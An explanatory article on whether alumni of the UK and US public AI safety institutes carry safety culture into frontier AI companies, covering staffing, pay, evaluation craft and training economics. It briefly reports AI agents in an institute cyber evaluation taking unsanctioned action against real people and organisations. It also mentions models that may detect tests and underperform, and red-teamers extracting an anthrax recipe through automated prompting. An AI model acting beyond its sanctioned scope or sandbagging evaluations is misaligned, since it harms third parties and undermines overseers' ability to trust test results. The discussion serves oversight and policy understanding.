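# Whether alumni of public AI safety institutions carry safety culture into frontier AI companies

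## Public AI safety institutions and how they are staffed

A public AI safety institution, or public lab, is a government-funded body that tests advanced AI systems or researches how to make them safe. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, a small centre inside the Department of Commerce. Both compete for staff with frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some alumni of public labs go on to work for these companies. They may bring a habit of caution with them, or they may simply be skilled recruits trained partly at public expense. There is little direct evidence on this question, and much of the argument rests on inference from other groups and industries.

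### What the two institutions do

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading models before and after release, research safeguards, and brief ministers and allied governments. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, plus policy and operations teams. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express puts the total staff at roughly 100, which is probably somewhat low. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget included it. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent,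 so the new annual budget is unclear.

The US body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center is industry's main government contact for testing and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, mostly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

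CAISI is much smaller than the UK institute. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of $15 million for the year because it includes half of a two-year government loan, which makes the UK budget almost six times as large. It also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. That ratio would imply that CAISI has a few dozen people, but no official headcount confirms this.

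Both bodies can examine unreleased models. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

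Companies grant all this access voluntarily, and neither institution can order a company to change or withhold a model. Accounts differ on how much access staff get. According to the New York Times report, UK researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, whereas the institute claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Its recruiters have advertised a narrower kind of access, the chance to study reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) from several companies at once. How much staff see of a company's methods affects what they know when they leave, and so what a future employer gains by hiring them.

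### Four terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. At the UK institute, the New York Times reporter watched four experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, which it refused to give. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Staff pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness. Other evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which testers can score any model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI developed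 with the US centre to help agencies judge a model's risks.

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with speed or profit. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 it defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety issues the attention they warrant as an overriding priority. Chernobyl is an example of poor safety culture. On the night of the accident, the crew went ahead with a delayed turbine test at a lower power than the test plan called for, with the emergency cooling system disconnected. The advisory group at first mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 it gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design and found the safety culture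 deficient among designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

Of the two parts of the definition, alumni can take only the attitudes with them to a new employer. The new employer has its own organisational arrangements, which determine who may stop a project, whose objection counts, and what happens to someone who raises one.

A safety norm is one expectation within a safety culture, for example that a failed test delays a release. Anthropic followed a related norm when it kept its Mythos model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Norms are easier to trace than cultures because an outsider can at least check whether a release went ahead.

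Capabilities work mainly makes AI models more capable rather than safer, though many tasks do some of both. For example, an engineer who rewrites training software so that the same chips can train a larger model is doing capabilities work.

### Why staff leave

Pay is the most visible reason. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed on 7 June 2026, lists five salary levels and says that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The advertised post, on a team that studies whether models can deceive their testers, was expected to be at Level 4. About half of a Level 4 salary is base pay and the rest is a "technical allowance", which the institute's *Careers* page explains is ordinary salary under a civil service name. The distinction matters mainly for pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97% of base pay alone, or roughly £12,800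 a year at that level.

In the United States, federal law sets the pay ceiling. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute that argues for paying technical staff more, lists the limits for 2025.

| Post | Annual pay | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Level 4 researcher | £85,000–£95,000 | Base and allowance, before pension | AI Security Institute |
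| UK institute, Level 7 | £145,000 | Base and allowance, before pension | AI Security Institute |
| US federal employee below executive rank | Up to $195,200 | Salary, 2025 | Mahmood |
| The same, with awards and bonuses | Up to $250,600 | Total pay, 2025 | Mahmood |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Up to $555,000 | Base salary | Tang |

The OpenAI figure comes from a Bloomberg report by Tang (2026), *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. The head of preparedness is responsible for seeing that the company develops and releases its models safely. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, the top UK salary is worth about $195,000, so the OpenAI post pays nearly three times as much. This comparison overstates the gap because the OpenAI job is a leadership post and $555,000 is the top of its range, whereas the New York Times report treats £145,000 as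 the limit for UK staff below senior leadership.

An ordinary researcher's pay would be better compared with that of an ordinary safety researcher at a company, but the nearest figure is Mahmood's for software engineers. He puts their median pay in the AI industry above $500,000, about four times a Level 4 salary, using data from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. Totals on that site normally include shares, so the figure compares American pay in cash and shares with British pay in cash alone. Companies clearly pay more, but the figure doesn't show how much more they pay for the same safety work in the same city.

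No government can match the equity that AI companies offer, which gives employees a share in the company's growth. According to the New York Times report, Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion. A stake held throughout would have grown some 225 times, before dilution from later share issues. People joining now cannot count on similar growth, and employees cannot always sell shares in a private company when they want to. Mahmood notes that experts who join the US government may have to give up most of their holdings in private technology companies because of conflict-of-interest rules. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, sold his Anthropic stake after he joined.

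But staff knew about the pay when they took the job. Many at the UK institute turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to the same report, and some called it a "tour of duty". The advertisement also mentions colleagues who had already worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so some staff would be returning to industry if they joined a company. Pay explains why industry remains attractive to staff better than it explains why a particular person leaves in a given year.

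Some appointments are temporary from the start. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that Mahmood describes, places technologists in agencies for one or two years. A separate scheme lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profit bodies, and a third category of appointment lets outside experts work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping a private job. These are general federal routes, and there is no record of how many of CAISSI's staff came through them. One of the centre's teams takes part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page. The UK advertisement names no end date but mentions secondments, temporary postings after which people return to their original employer. Anyone counting alumni has to decide how to treat secondees, who leave the public lab without resigning when their posting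 ends.

Workload is harder to document. The UK institute's technical staff cover seven listed research fields, from cyber misuse to human influence, and they published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. That is a demanding pace for a body of this size, but any claim that it has driven staff to leave is still a guess.

In Washington, politics has unsettled the staff as well. The White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reports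 that staff have left, but not how many or where they went. At the end of September, none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

The UK institute's leadership has also changed, though less dramatically. Its chief scientist has left that post. By September it had a new director, Henry de Zoete (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The same month, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, would give up her full-time role, citing personal circumstances, but stay with the institute as vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

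### Where the question comes from

Interest in how a public lab affects the wider supply of safety researchers goes back to proposals for an international lab. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager et al., 2023) described four kinds of body that governments might create together. One was an "AI Safety Project", which would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them the computing power and model access to do large-scale safety research. Its precedents were big scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

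Most of the scientists who use CERN's machines belong to universities elsewhere, and many of CERN's own contracts are fixed-term. A safety lab staffed this way would have regular turnover. A supporter could count this as a benefit, because departing staff would take the lab's methods to their next employers, and a lab of a few hundred people could in time influence a field of many thousands. The benefit depends on where they go and whether anyone there listens to them.

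Ho and colleagues worried that a well-equipped public project might draw safety researchers away from the frontier companies, where people build the most advanced models. If safety researchers do the most good inside those companies, then everyone the public lab recruits is a loss to a company's own safety work, and turnover at the lab becomes a way of making up for that loss. Both this objection and the hope that alumni will carry safety culture into companies assume that it matters who is inside the company, so someone who doubts that assumption has little reason to accept either.

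The argument that governments should value public labs partly for the people they release into industry is mostly implicit. Officials who talk about rotation usually mean moving experts from industry into government. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the US centre needed the resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". His difficulty was attracting experts who could easily earn more outside government. A policy of short tours also produces alumni, whether or not anyone has planned for them.

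Alumni may bring skill in evaluation and an expectation of caution to the companies that decide how AI gets built, so that the public keeps benefiting after they leave. A more sceptical view is that the companies hire them to move faster, and the public, having paid to train them, has to start again with their replacements.

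## The case that alumni bring safety skills and norms into companies

Supporters of alumni moving into companies think that the people who work at a company partly determine how it trains models, when it releases them, and how it responds to bad results. An alumnus could bring four things, each of which could help on its own: testing skills that papers don't convey, habits formed at the public lab, contacts in government, and a voice inside the company before decisions are made.

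Most of the published argument concerns safety-minded people in general. It carries over to alumni only as far as they resemble those people.

### Why safety-minded people join companies

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is the most careful version of this case. Carlsmith, who has never worked at a public lab, studied AI risk for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and then joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.

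Carlsmith argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to study safety on the most advanced models and share the results, set an example in how to test for danger, show the public alarming behaviour in their own systems, and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do these things, and that their value currently outweighs the harm the company does by intensifying the race to build advanced AI, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

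But his case for taking the job doesn't depend on it. He thinks a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall, and says he knows people who do. He also gives the main reason to doubt this, which is that an employee will by default strengthen whatever the employer is already doing. An alumnus would therefore need a job whose own effect on safety outweighs the general help it gives the company.

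Some people who want to slow AI development think they should do so from outside AI companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that safety research must also advance, and that many useful things companies can do, such as sharing evidence of danger, make restraint easier to achieve.

He has several doubts about the move. Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and he admits that he is adding to the problem. His colleagues may change his views for bad reasons. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs its approval only for writing about his work there, but he expects informal pressure too. Outsiders may also read his move as an endorsement, so he states that he puts at least a 10% probability on this technology destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan for preventing it. He is also wary of any story in which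 Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost. That doubt matters a great deal for alumni, because a norm such as delaying a release after a failed test is most valuable when the delay is expensive.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, is also cautious. Its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) recommends certain company jobs in safety research, governance and information security, but advises against most others unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", but that influencing the culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It also lists the UK and US institutes among the best alternatives to a company job, partly because people can develop many of the same skills there.

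80,000 Hours' newer page, *What should you do next?*, is more urgent. It tells company employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". This advice is about how people already inside companies should use their position, and two of the page's three examples from OpenAI are people who left. One of them, Jade Leung, went from OpenAI to the UK institute, the opposite of the move discussed here.

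### Testing skill that papers do not teach

The easiest way to judge the claim about skill is to follow one evaluation from start to finish. The example here is a test of whether a model can carry out a long attack on a corporate network, like the 32-step exercise mentioned earlier. It is a simplified illustration, not a record of how either institute ran a particular test.

The testers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might misuse the system, against whom, and with what resources. An untrained criminal would need the model to do nearly everything, so the testers should measure how far the model gets alone. A state agency already has skilled hackers, so for that threat it is better to measure how much time the model saves an expert. Using the first test to draw conclusions about the second threat is a serious mistake, even if the test results are accurate.

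Then they design the test. They build a practice network, divide the attack into steps and decide how to score partial progress. A human expert should complete the exercise to show that it is possible. If one step is needlessly awkward, every model may stop there, and the score will reflect that step more than hacking ability. The testers also have to keep the model inside the practice network. AISI, the UK institute, has disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its staff presumably learned something about containment from the incident, but it also shows that working at a public lab doesn't make anyone an expert in it.

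The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. The testers give it suitable software tools, let it work for a long time and, if they can get one, use a version that does not refuse the task. When it fails, they read its working to find out why. It may have misread a tool's output or lost track of its notes. They fix what they can and run the test again. The procedure has no set stopping point. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, so if the team had stopped after five, it might have reported that the safeguards held.

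When the model fails every time, the testers must decide whether this null result means anything, which depends partly on how many attempts they made. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, yet an attacker who could run it 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. At the 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, while a hundred rule out those above about 3%.

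No formula can show whether the attempts were a fair test of the model's ability. The tools may have been faulty, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability. To check, an experienced tester will try the same set-up on a model already known to have the ability, make the task easier until something succeeds, and read enough of the model's working to notice when a failure looks odd.

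Readers can learn the threat model, test layout, scoring and statistics from a published paper, but it is much harder to learn from one when to stop eliciting and which failures to distrust. These judgements are tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and passes mainly by working alongside someone who has it. The sociologist Harry Collins found in the 1970s that laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser did not succeed from published papers alone; they needed contact with people who had already built one. AI testing may be easier to copy, since much of it is software. *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, a profile on the site of the AI safety research training programme MATS, mentions two open-source evaluations that Souly, a member of the institute's red team, worked on, and a company can download these without hiring her.

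Alumni add skill only if companies are short of this judgement and give alumni work that uses it. The judgement must also be usable outside the team that developed it, which is uncertain. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge in teams that work together over long periods. One person may carry away only part of what such a team knows. This part of the case would fail if company teams without alumni found the same abilities in the same models, as quickly and with as few false null results.

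### Habits from a first serious job

People tend to learn what is normal at work from their first serious job, when they have little to compare it with, and some of what they learn stays with them. Organisational researchers call this career imprinting. In *Career Imprints* (2005), Monica Higgins used the term for the capabilities, connections, confidence and ways of thinking that people share because they worked for the same employer in the same period.

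A public lab could teach its staff useful habits because it has no product to sell. A tester there who finds a dangerous ability in a model has done the job well, and nobody loses revenue. After a few years, the tester may take it for granted that unwelcome results get written up and passed on. A junior employee who saw the institute disclose its own testing incident might come to regard such disclosure as normal. An alumnus who expected the same at a company would ask for incident reports, perhaps repeatedly.

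This works best for people who arrive young. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, was 25 when the New York Times reporter met him. But the institute also recruits from industry, and those recruits may have spent their formative years at a company. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he left, Irving says that when he moved from DeepMind he believed most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders".

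Irving's account is one of the few by an alumnus that bears directly on imprinting, and it supports the idea that a workplace shapes what its staff think is important. But it also gives some reason to doubt that alumni carry safety culture into companies. The imprint he describes came from a company and weakened when he spent two years somewhere else, so an imprint from a public lab might weaken in the same way at a company. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that people who join companies may come to take the risks less seriously because of those around them.

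For imprinting to carry safety culture into companies, the public lab's norms have to differ from the company's and last after the person has changed colleagues, managers and pay. A fair test would compare alumni with colleagues of similar age, role and prior concern about AI risk. If the alumni were no more likely to report a bad result or ask for a delay, or if the difference disappeared within a year or two, that would mean imprinting has little effect. The comparison has to account for prior concern because people who turn down far higher pay to work at a public lab were probably cautious before they got there.

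### Knowing whom to call

Suppose a company's testers discover, shortly before a release, that a model gives more help with a dangerous task than earlier tests suggested. They may need government expertise to judge how serious this is. If they go through the company's formal contacts, their message may pass through lawyers and policy staff and then wait with an official who cannot assess it. An alumnus may know which team can assess it, what evidence that team will ask for, and whom to call. Former colleagues may also take the report more seriously because they know the person making it.

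Staff at a public lab acquire this kind of knowledge. Irving describes meetings between civil servants and specialists in machine learning, law and policy, and he helped with the technical wording of the commitments companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Elizabeth Kelly worked at the White House before becoming the founding director of the US institute, and she now heads Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* page. She must know many officials, though her current title does not suggest that her main job is reporting dangerous results.

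An alumnus's government contacts can speed things up only if the company lets the alumnus call them and they still hold their jobs. The US centre has changed directors so often that an alumnus's contacts there may not stay useful for long. These calls are private, so the lack of a well-documented example proves little. Better evidence would come from comparing how long companies with and without alumni take to report a problem to a government after discovering it. If companies with alumni were no faster, the contacts would not be helping in the way supporters hope.

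The same contacts can serve the company's commercial interests. Matt Clifford helped build the government taskforce that became the UK institute, and he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He was a founder and adviser rather than a tester, so he is an imperfect example of an alumnus. In The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy objects that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company soon after leaving government may weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* more bluntly treats his access to politicians and officials as a lobbying asset. The Next Web stresses that nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly.

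Brake's objection is a good one, and it also applies, less strongly, to ordinary testers. A former tester knows what evidence convinces officials and can use that knowledge to report a danger or to play one down. If alumni used their contacts mostly for procurement, lobbying or advance notice of policy, the company would benefit rather than the public.

### A voice before the decision

An outside tester usually gets a model when it is nearly finished. By then the company has paid for the training and may have a release date and waiting customers. The tester can still report a problem, but the company has already made many of the important choices. An employee can object earlier, while colleagues are still choosing what to train the model to do or deciding which test score should count as a failure. That score is much easier to agree on before anyone knows the result.

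Outside access also depends on other people's decisions. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But it also reports that a less safeguarded version of a frontier model went only to a limited number of vetted American organisations, which raised concern that US controls could restrict British scrutiny. An employee of the company that built the model is less likely to face this obstacle.

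Some evidence suggests that employees do speak up. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee who owns equity in the company described arguing internally for steps that would cost it money, and reported not noticing the equity affecting those arguments. Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee did not say whether Anthropic had taken any of the steps. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained meaningful clarifications and commitments. In that case the company did respond to its staff, but about politics rather than the release of a model.

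In his reply in the same discussion, Carlsmith openly acknowledges the conflict of interest. Staff who hold equity may lose a lot of money if they choose safety over commercial success. He decided to accept his shares, partly to donate some of the money and partly for his own security, and to reconsider later. One participant suggested that holding shares might even help, since colleagues may listen more readily to someone who stands to lose as much as they do. Alumni coming from civil service salaries will face the same conflict, perhaps with less savings to fall back on if they quit.

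Alumni who join a company can do little for safety there without some standing. 80,000 Hours points out that people take criticism far more seriously when it comes from a high performer, and that bad arguments for caution can make caution itself look foolish. A newcomer from a public lab may therefore need a year or more of good work before their objections have much influence. They must also hear about a decision in time to object. Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety cases and on methods for controlling AI systems at the UK institute, now monitors AI agents for misalignment at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak* profile. MATS also lists a former member of the institute's control team who has joined OpenAI's alignment team. Both could notice problems early in these roles, but their job title, Member of Technical Staff, doesn't show whether they have a say in releases.

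Alumni would not be changing much if they rarely learned of decisions before the company made them, or if the company regularly heard their objections but kept the same release date and safeguards. Outsiders can't see most of this. A company could let an auditor read its record of internal objections, which would be better evidence than the recollections of people who are pleased with their choice of employer or regret it.

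Irving, who has worked at both AI companies and a public institute, does not make this argument for joining a company. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explains that he expected to have much more influence at AISI than on a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He thinks most people at the companies mean well, but that market forces constantly push them towards speed. He left the institute in 2026 to start a non-profit research organisation.

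### What companies' own safety staff may lack

Frontier companies already employ many safety researchers, so it isn't obvious that a few more would matter. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one extra researcher will not substantially improve a company's chances of making advanced AI safe, even if that person resists the pressures of the job.

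The best argument that alumni bring safety skills is that they may have tested several companies' models, whereas a company's own staff mostly study the models they helped to build. Souly has contributed to pre-release testing for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK and US institutes have also jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities and found them weaker than those of the leading American closed models.

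This kind of comparison helps testers interpret null results. If a test reveals an ability in one company's model but not in a similar model from another, the tester at least knows that the test can detect the ability, and can look for what differs between the two. Comparison also shows whether a weakness comes from one company's training or is common across the industry. Someone who has seen only one model may think a defect is normal because they have never seen a model without it.

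Irving's later account suggests that alumni could also broaden the safety work done inside companies. He thinks this work falls within a fairly narrow range, partly because companies do what their access to large models makes easy, and partly because of culture and groupthink. A researcher from outside might suggest something the team has stopped considering. This argument is weak if companies hire only alumni who already share their approach, and they may well do so.

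Confidentiality limits what alumni can pass on. A former tester should not tell OpenAI what was wrong with an unreleased Anthropic model, so the new employer gains few facts but a better sense of where to look. Companies can also find people with broad experience at independent testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, or at other companies. Korbak, for example, has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The particular advantage of public labs is that their staff may have tested models with the safeguards removed, alongside government specialists in weapons and cyber security. A company could measure this advantage by having alumni and its own testers examine the same model separately, then counting the weaknesses that only one group found.

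## The case that the public pays to train company staff

Critics object that when companies hire alumni, public money has covered part of the cost of training and choosing the companies' staff, the alumni help build more capable models, and the public lab has fewer experienced people left to check those models. Each harm can occur without the others. For example, an alumnus who joins a charity takes as much experience out of the public lab as one who joins OpenAI, and a company may gain little from someone the state spent heavily to train.

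There appear to be no published figures for what either institute spends on training a recruit, or for what a company saves by hiring someone already trained there. The economic part of the case therefore rests on theory and evidence about other employers.

### General and specific training

In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general from firm-specific on-the-job training. General training makes a worker more productive at many employers. A machinist trained in the army, for example, can use the skill at an aircraft manufacturer. Firm-specific training raises productivity mainly at the employer that provides it. A public lab provides both, since its staff learn to draw out a model's hidden abilities, which every frontier company can use, and to get a paper cleared by a government department, which few companies need.

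Becker concluded that firms in a competitive labour market will not pay for general training, so trainees pay for it by accepting a lower wage while they learn. Suppose an employer spends £50,000 teaching a skill that makes a worker worth £20,000 a year more to every firm in the industry. Rivals will offer that worker £20,000 a year more. The employer must match the offer or lose the worker, and either way it never recovers the £50,000. In Becker's notation, the trainee's wage is *W* = *MP* − *C*, where *MP* is the value of what the trainee could produce by working full-time and *C* is the whole cost of the training, including the work that goes undone. Training specific to one firm is safer for the employer because rivals won't pay extra for it. But both sides lose if the worker leaves, so they tend to share the cost.

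Becker's main exception was the American military, which paid for much of its pilots' training and then paid them less than the airlines did. It attracted plenty of trainees but lost many once they had qualified. Well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Irving said in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026 that AISI, too, finds strong junior people much easier to hire than senior researchers. But civilian researchers can normally resign, whereas military pilots must first complete a fixed term of service.

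### Who keeps the benefit

Becker's theory poses a problem for the critics because it implies that, in a fully competitive market, a company has to pay an alumnus the full value of what they learned at the public lab. The alumnus then benefits from the public's spending through a higher salary, and the company gains nothing from it.

Real labour markets are not perfectly competitive. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) reviewed evidence that many employers do pay for general training. American temporary-work agencies, for example, taught computer skills for free to people who were under no obligation to stay. Acemoglu and Pischke argue that employers do this because pay often rises more slowly than productivity as workers become more skilled. If a worker with training *τ* produces *f*(*τ*) and earns *w*(*τ*), the employer keeps *f*(*τ*) − *w*(*τ*). When this gap widens with training,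 the employer profits from providing more training, up to the point where the cost of a little more equals the extra profit: *c*′(*τ*) = *f*′(*τ*) − *w*′(*τ*). If the gap were the same at every skill level, the employer would have no reason to train anyone.

The gap can widen for several reasons. Changing jobs is hard, so a skilled worker may accept lower pay than a rival would eventually offer. Rivals may not know how much a worker has learned. General skills may also be more useful when a worker knows the firm well. This seems likely in AI, where a tester who understands a company's own training system can do more with the same testing skill.

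Acemoglu and Pischke's amendment makes it more plausible that the public is subsidizing companies. A company may keep some of the value of an alumnus's training, and it might have paid for that training itself if the public lab had not. However, the harder companies compete for alumni, the more of that value goes to the alumni.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They cover one recruit's three years at a public lab and are in thousands of pounds. The market salary is what a company would have paid the same person in the same year.

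| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the recruit's work to the state | 50 | 110 | 150 | 310 |
| Public salary | 90 | 95 | 100 | 285 |
| Cost of mentors' time | 40 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| State's gain or loss | −80 | 0 | +45 | −35 |
| Market salary | 120 | 130 | 140 | 390 |
| Pay the recruit gives up | 30 | 35 | 40 | 105 |

The state spends £345,000 on salary and mentors and receives work worth £310,000, so it has subsidised the recruit's training by £35,000. If the work had been worth at least £345,000, there would have been no subsidy, even if the recruit then left for a company that had paid nothing towards the training.

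The recruit has given up £105,000 in pay, which is three-quarters of the combined loss of £140,000. Some of that sacrifice may not be payment for training, since some people accept lower pay because they think the work is important. But the market salary used here excludes company shares, and including them would make the sacrifice larger.

Whether the state gains or loses depends heavily on how long the recruit stays. The state would lose £80,000 if the recruit left after one year or after two. If the recruit stayed a fourth year, with the same salary and output as in the third but no mentoring, the state would be £15,000 ahead.

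The company's gain is separate from the state's loss. Suppose the training makes the alumnus worth £60,000 a year more to the company. If competition forces the company to pay the full £60,000 in extra salary, it gains nothing. If it pays only £40,000 extra, it gains £20,000 a year, and within two years it has gained more than the state lost. It could gain just as much from an alumnus whose training had lost the state nothing.

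Real figures would be hard to agree on. Acemoglu and Pischke discuss a German study from 1991 that tried to measure what apprentices cost their employers. The average apprentice cost 29,573 marks a year and produced work worth 11,711, a net cost of about 17,900. Leaving out part-time trainers, whom the firm would have employed anyway, cuts the net cost to about 6,300. If skilled work is also worth twice what firms pay for it, the average firm gains about 5,400 marks, although the largest firms still lose about 7,600. An estimate for a public lab would be even less certain, because its findings have no market price. An early warning about a dangerous model could be worth more than the lab's annual budget, or nothing if ministers ignored it.

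### Finding out who is good

Companies also save on screening, the work of finding out which recruits are good. Becker treated spending on screening as a specific investment as long as the employer can hide what it learns from other firms. A public lab can hide little of what it learns about its staff. Its researchers put their names on published papers, and company engineers see its testers' work when the lab examines the company's models. A company can wait to see who does well and then make them an offer.

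The state also pays for recruits who turn out badly. If half the recruits in the invented example proved unsuited to the work and left after a year, each successful recruit would cost the state a further £80,000. Acemoglu and Pischke describe employers who know their workers' ability when rivals do not. These employers can pay good workers less than they are worth and still keep them, because rivals suspect that anyone looking for a job is someone the last employer was happy to lose. A lab that publishes its staff's work gives up much of this advantage.

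But companies sometimes train and screen people who later work for the state. A count of departures alone omits what the public gains from people like Irving, who came to AISI from industry. A fair account of the subsidy would subtract that gain.

### What alumni add to frontier development

The second harm is that hiring alumni may speed up capabilities work, regardless of who paid for their training. A company hires people it expects to be worth more than they cost, and its business is building more capable models. An alumnus on a safety team may free a colleague for capabilities work, or help the company finish its tests and release a model sooner. Some of the alumnus's skills may also be directly useful for capabilities work. If faster progress is dangerous, the public could lose from such a hire even if the state had made a profit on the training.

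A company's reasons for hiring do differ from the public's, but this argument also depends on the assumption that whatever is worth money to a company speeds it up. A company might pay an evaluator mainly to avoid a scandal, a lawsuit or a dangerous release, in which case the evaluator would earn the salary by occasionally slowing the company down.

If all of the UK institute's hundred or so technical staff joined a company of 5,000 people, the company's workforce would grow by about 2%. A critic could reply that AI specialists are scarce and that a few can make a large difference. Frazier (2025) made a similar point in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, when the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. He suggested that the displaced staff could reshape the industry if they clustered at particular companies, and noted that only 205 people had received doctorates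 in AI in 2022. Comparing those two figures overstates the danger, because the 497 were NIST's probationary staff in general, and some of them worked on support for chip manufacturing. Frazier nevertheless refers to them as 500 AI experts.

### What the public lab loses

When an experienced tester leaves, the public lab loses their work and the time they spent teaching others. Juniors then learn more slowly, so more of them are at the stage where they cost more than they contribute. AISI already has trouble hiring senior researchers, so it may not replace one quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material published up to April 2026, also concludes that senior people are scarce across the field, but warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

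Researchers who leave a public lab for a company can no longer do some of what they did at the lab. Irving says the main advantages of his years at AISI were closeness to national security officials, policymakers and other governments. He says that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, and that officials abroad paid more attention to research by METR or Apollo when AISI presented it alongside its own. This access belongs mostly to the institution, so a successor can use it too, and the public's loss lasts until the lab has found someone as good and that person has learned the job.

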